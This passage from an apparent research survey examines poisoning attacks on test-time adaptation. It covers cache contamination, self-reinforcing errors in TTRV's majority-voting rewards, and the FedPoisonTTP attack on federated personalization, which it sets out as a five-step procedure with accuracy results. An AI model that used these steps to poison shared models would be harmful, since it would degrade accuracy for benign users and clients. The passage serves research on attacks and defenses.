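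Test-time prompt tuning usually adapts to one image at a time. As with MEMO, a malicious image can't affect the next user if the system resets after each image. *R-TPT* (2025) uses this kind of adaptation to defend against altered images.

A cache gives an attacker more opportunities because it carries information from one user's image to the next. If the model classifies a malicious picture of a dog as a cat with high confidence, it may store the picture's features under "cat" and then compare other users' dog pictures with them. The attacker might need only a few images if the cache keeps just the highest-confidence examples of each class.

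Searches found no attack designed to exploit this. The closest evidence comes from *The Illusion of Progress?* (2025), which mixed adversarial images into the input of eight methods that adapt continuously. Accuracy fell by more than one point for five of them. The suggested but unconfirmed reason is that some methods store the adversarial images in memory. An attack aimed at the memory might do more damage.

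*TTRV* (2025) extends majority voting to vision-language models. It rewards a model for predictions that appear often among its own outputs, so a common mistake could reinforce itself, as in the five-answer example. The searches found no poisoning test of this method either.

### Clients that share their updates

In federated learning, several devices or organizations, called clients, train a model together without sharing their data. Federated test-time personalization extends this to deployment. In each round, a server sends out a shared model, and each client adapts it to its own unlabeled inputs and returns the change in the weights. The server then combines the changes:

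$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^t + \eta\sum_i \frac{n_i}{\sum_j n_j}\,\Delta\theta_i^t,$$

where $\Delta\theta_i^t$ is client $i$'s change, $n_i$ is the number of samples behind it, and $\eta$ controls the size of the step. A malicious client can't see other clients' images or get its own into their batches, but its weight changes reach everyone in the next round.

The attacker in *FedPoisonTTP* sees only the shared models and prepares malicious images as follows:

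1. Compare recent shared models to estimate how the other clients usually change the weights.
2. Add the attacker's own planned change to predict the next shared model.
3. Optimize the images to cause wrong predictions on that surrogate, while keeping their internal features similar to those of ordinary images.
4. Adapt to the images and send the resulting change to the server.
5. When the real shared model arrives, use it to correct the surrogate.

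The main attack uses the high-entropy objective that Su and colleagues developed for a single shared model. In the experiments, five of the ten clients are malicious, and half of the images in each malicious client's batch are poisoned. The table compares the accuracy of clients that share updates through simple averaging with that of clients that adapt alone. The results under attack are for the benign clients.

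| Benchmark and method | Do clients share updates? | No attack | Under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10-C, TENT | No | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-10-C, TENT | Yes | 81.2% | 78.0% |
| CIFAR-10-C, CoTTA | No | 81.8% | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-10-C, CoTTA | Yes | 81.6% | 74.8% |
| CIFAR-100-C, TENT | No | 68.6% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-100-C, TENT | Yes | 68.1% | 55.2% |
| CIFAR-100-C, CoTTA | No | 66.2% | 61.7% |
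| CIFAR-100-C, CoTTA | Yes | 65.9% | 50.7% |

Simulations provide direct evidence that the attack harms other participants. With TENT on CIFAR-100-C, the attack lowered benign clients' accuracy by 13 percentage points, to just above the unadapted model's 53.2%, which removed nearly all the benefit of adaptation.

The CoTTA results are less clear. Benign clients lost 3 to 5 points even when they shared nothing and the attack could not reach them. Differences between clients' images could explain about one point of the loss on CIFAR-100-C, but not the rest. Some of CoTTA's apparent vulnerability must therefore have another cause.

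Sharing updates also barely helped these clients. Without an attack, it changed accuracy by half a point or less, and lowered it more often than it raised it. In this experiment, the clients could have avoided the attack by adapting alone, with almost no loss of accuracy. Sharing might help more when each client has little data.

The attacker hardly needed access to the other clients. With TENT on CIFAR-100-C, benign accuracy fell to 54.6% when the attacker knew the current weights and to 55.2% when the attacker relied on the surrogate model. Keeping the features ordinary made the attack about 3 points more damaging on CIFAR-100-C but slightly weaker on CIFAR-10-C.

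An attacker who fully controls a client can send the server a harmful weight change directly, without using poisoned images. The images matter more if the attacker controls only the client's data, for example by uploading pictures to an honest participating organization. *FedPoisonTTP* assumes control of both the data and the local training, so its results may understate what an attacker with that much control could do.

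The study also tested three other ways of combining updates, which gave similar results. None of them was designed to resist malicious clients, whereas taking the median of the updates is. A median guarantees little when half the clients are malicious, so a useful test of that defense would also need fewer malicious clients.
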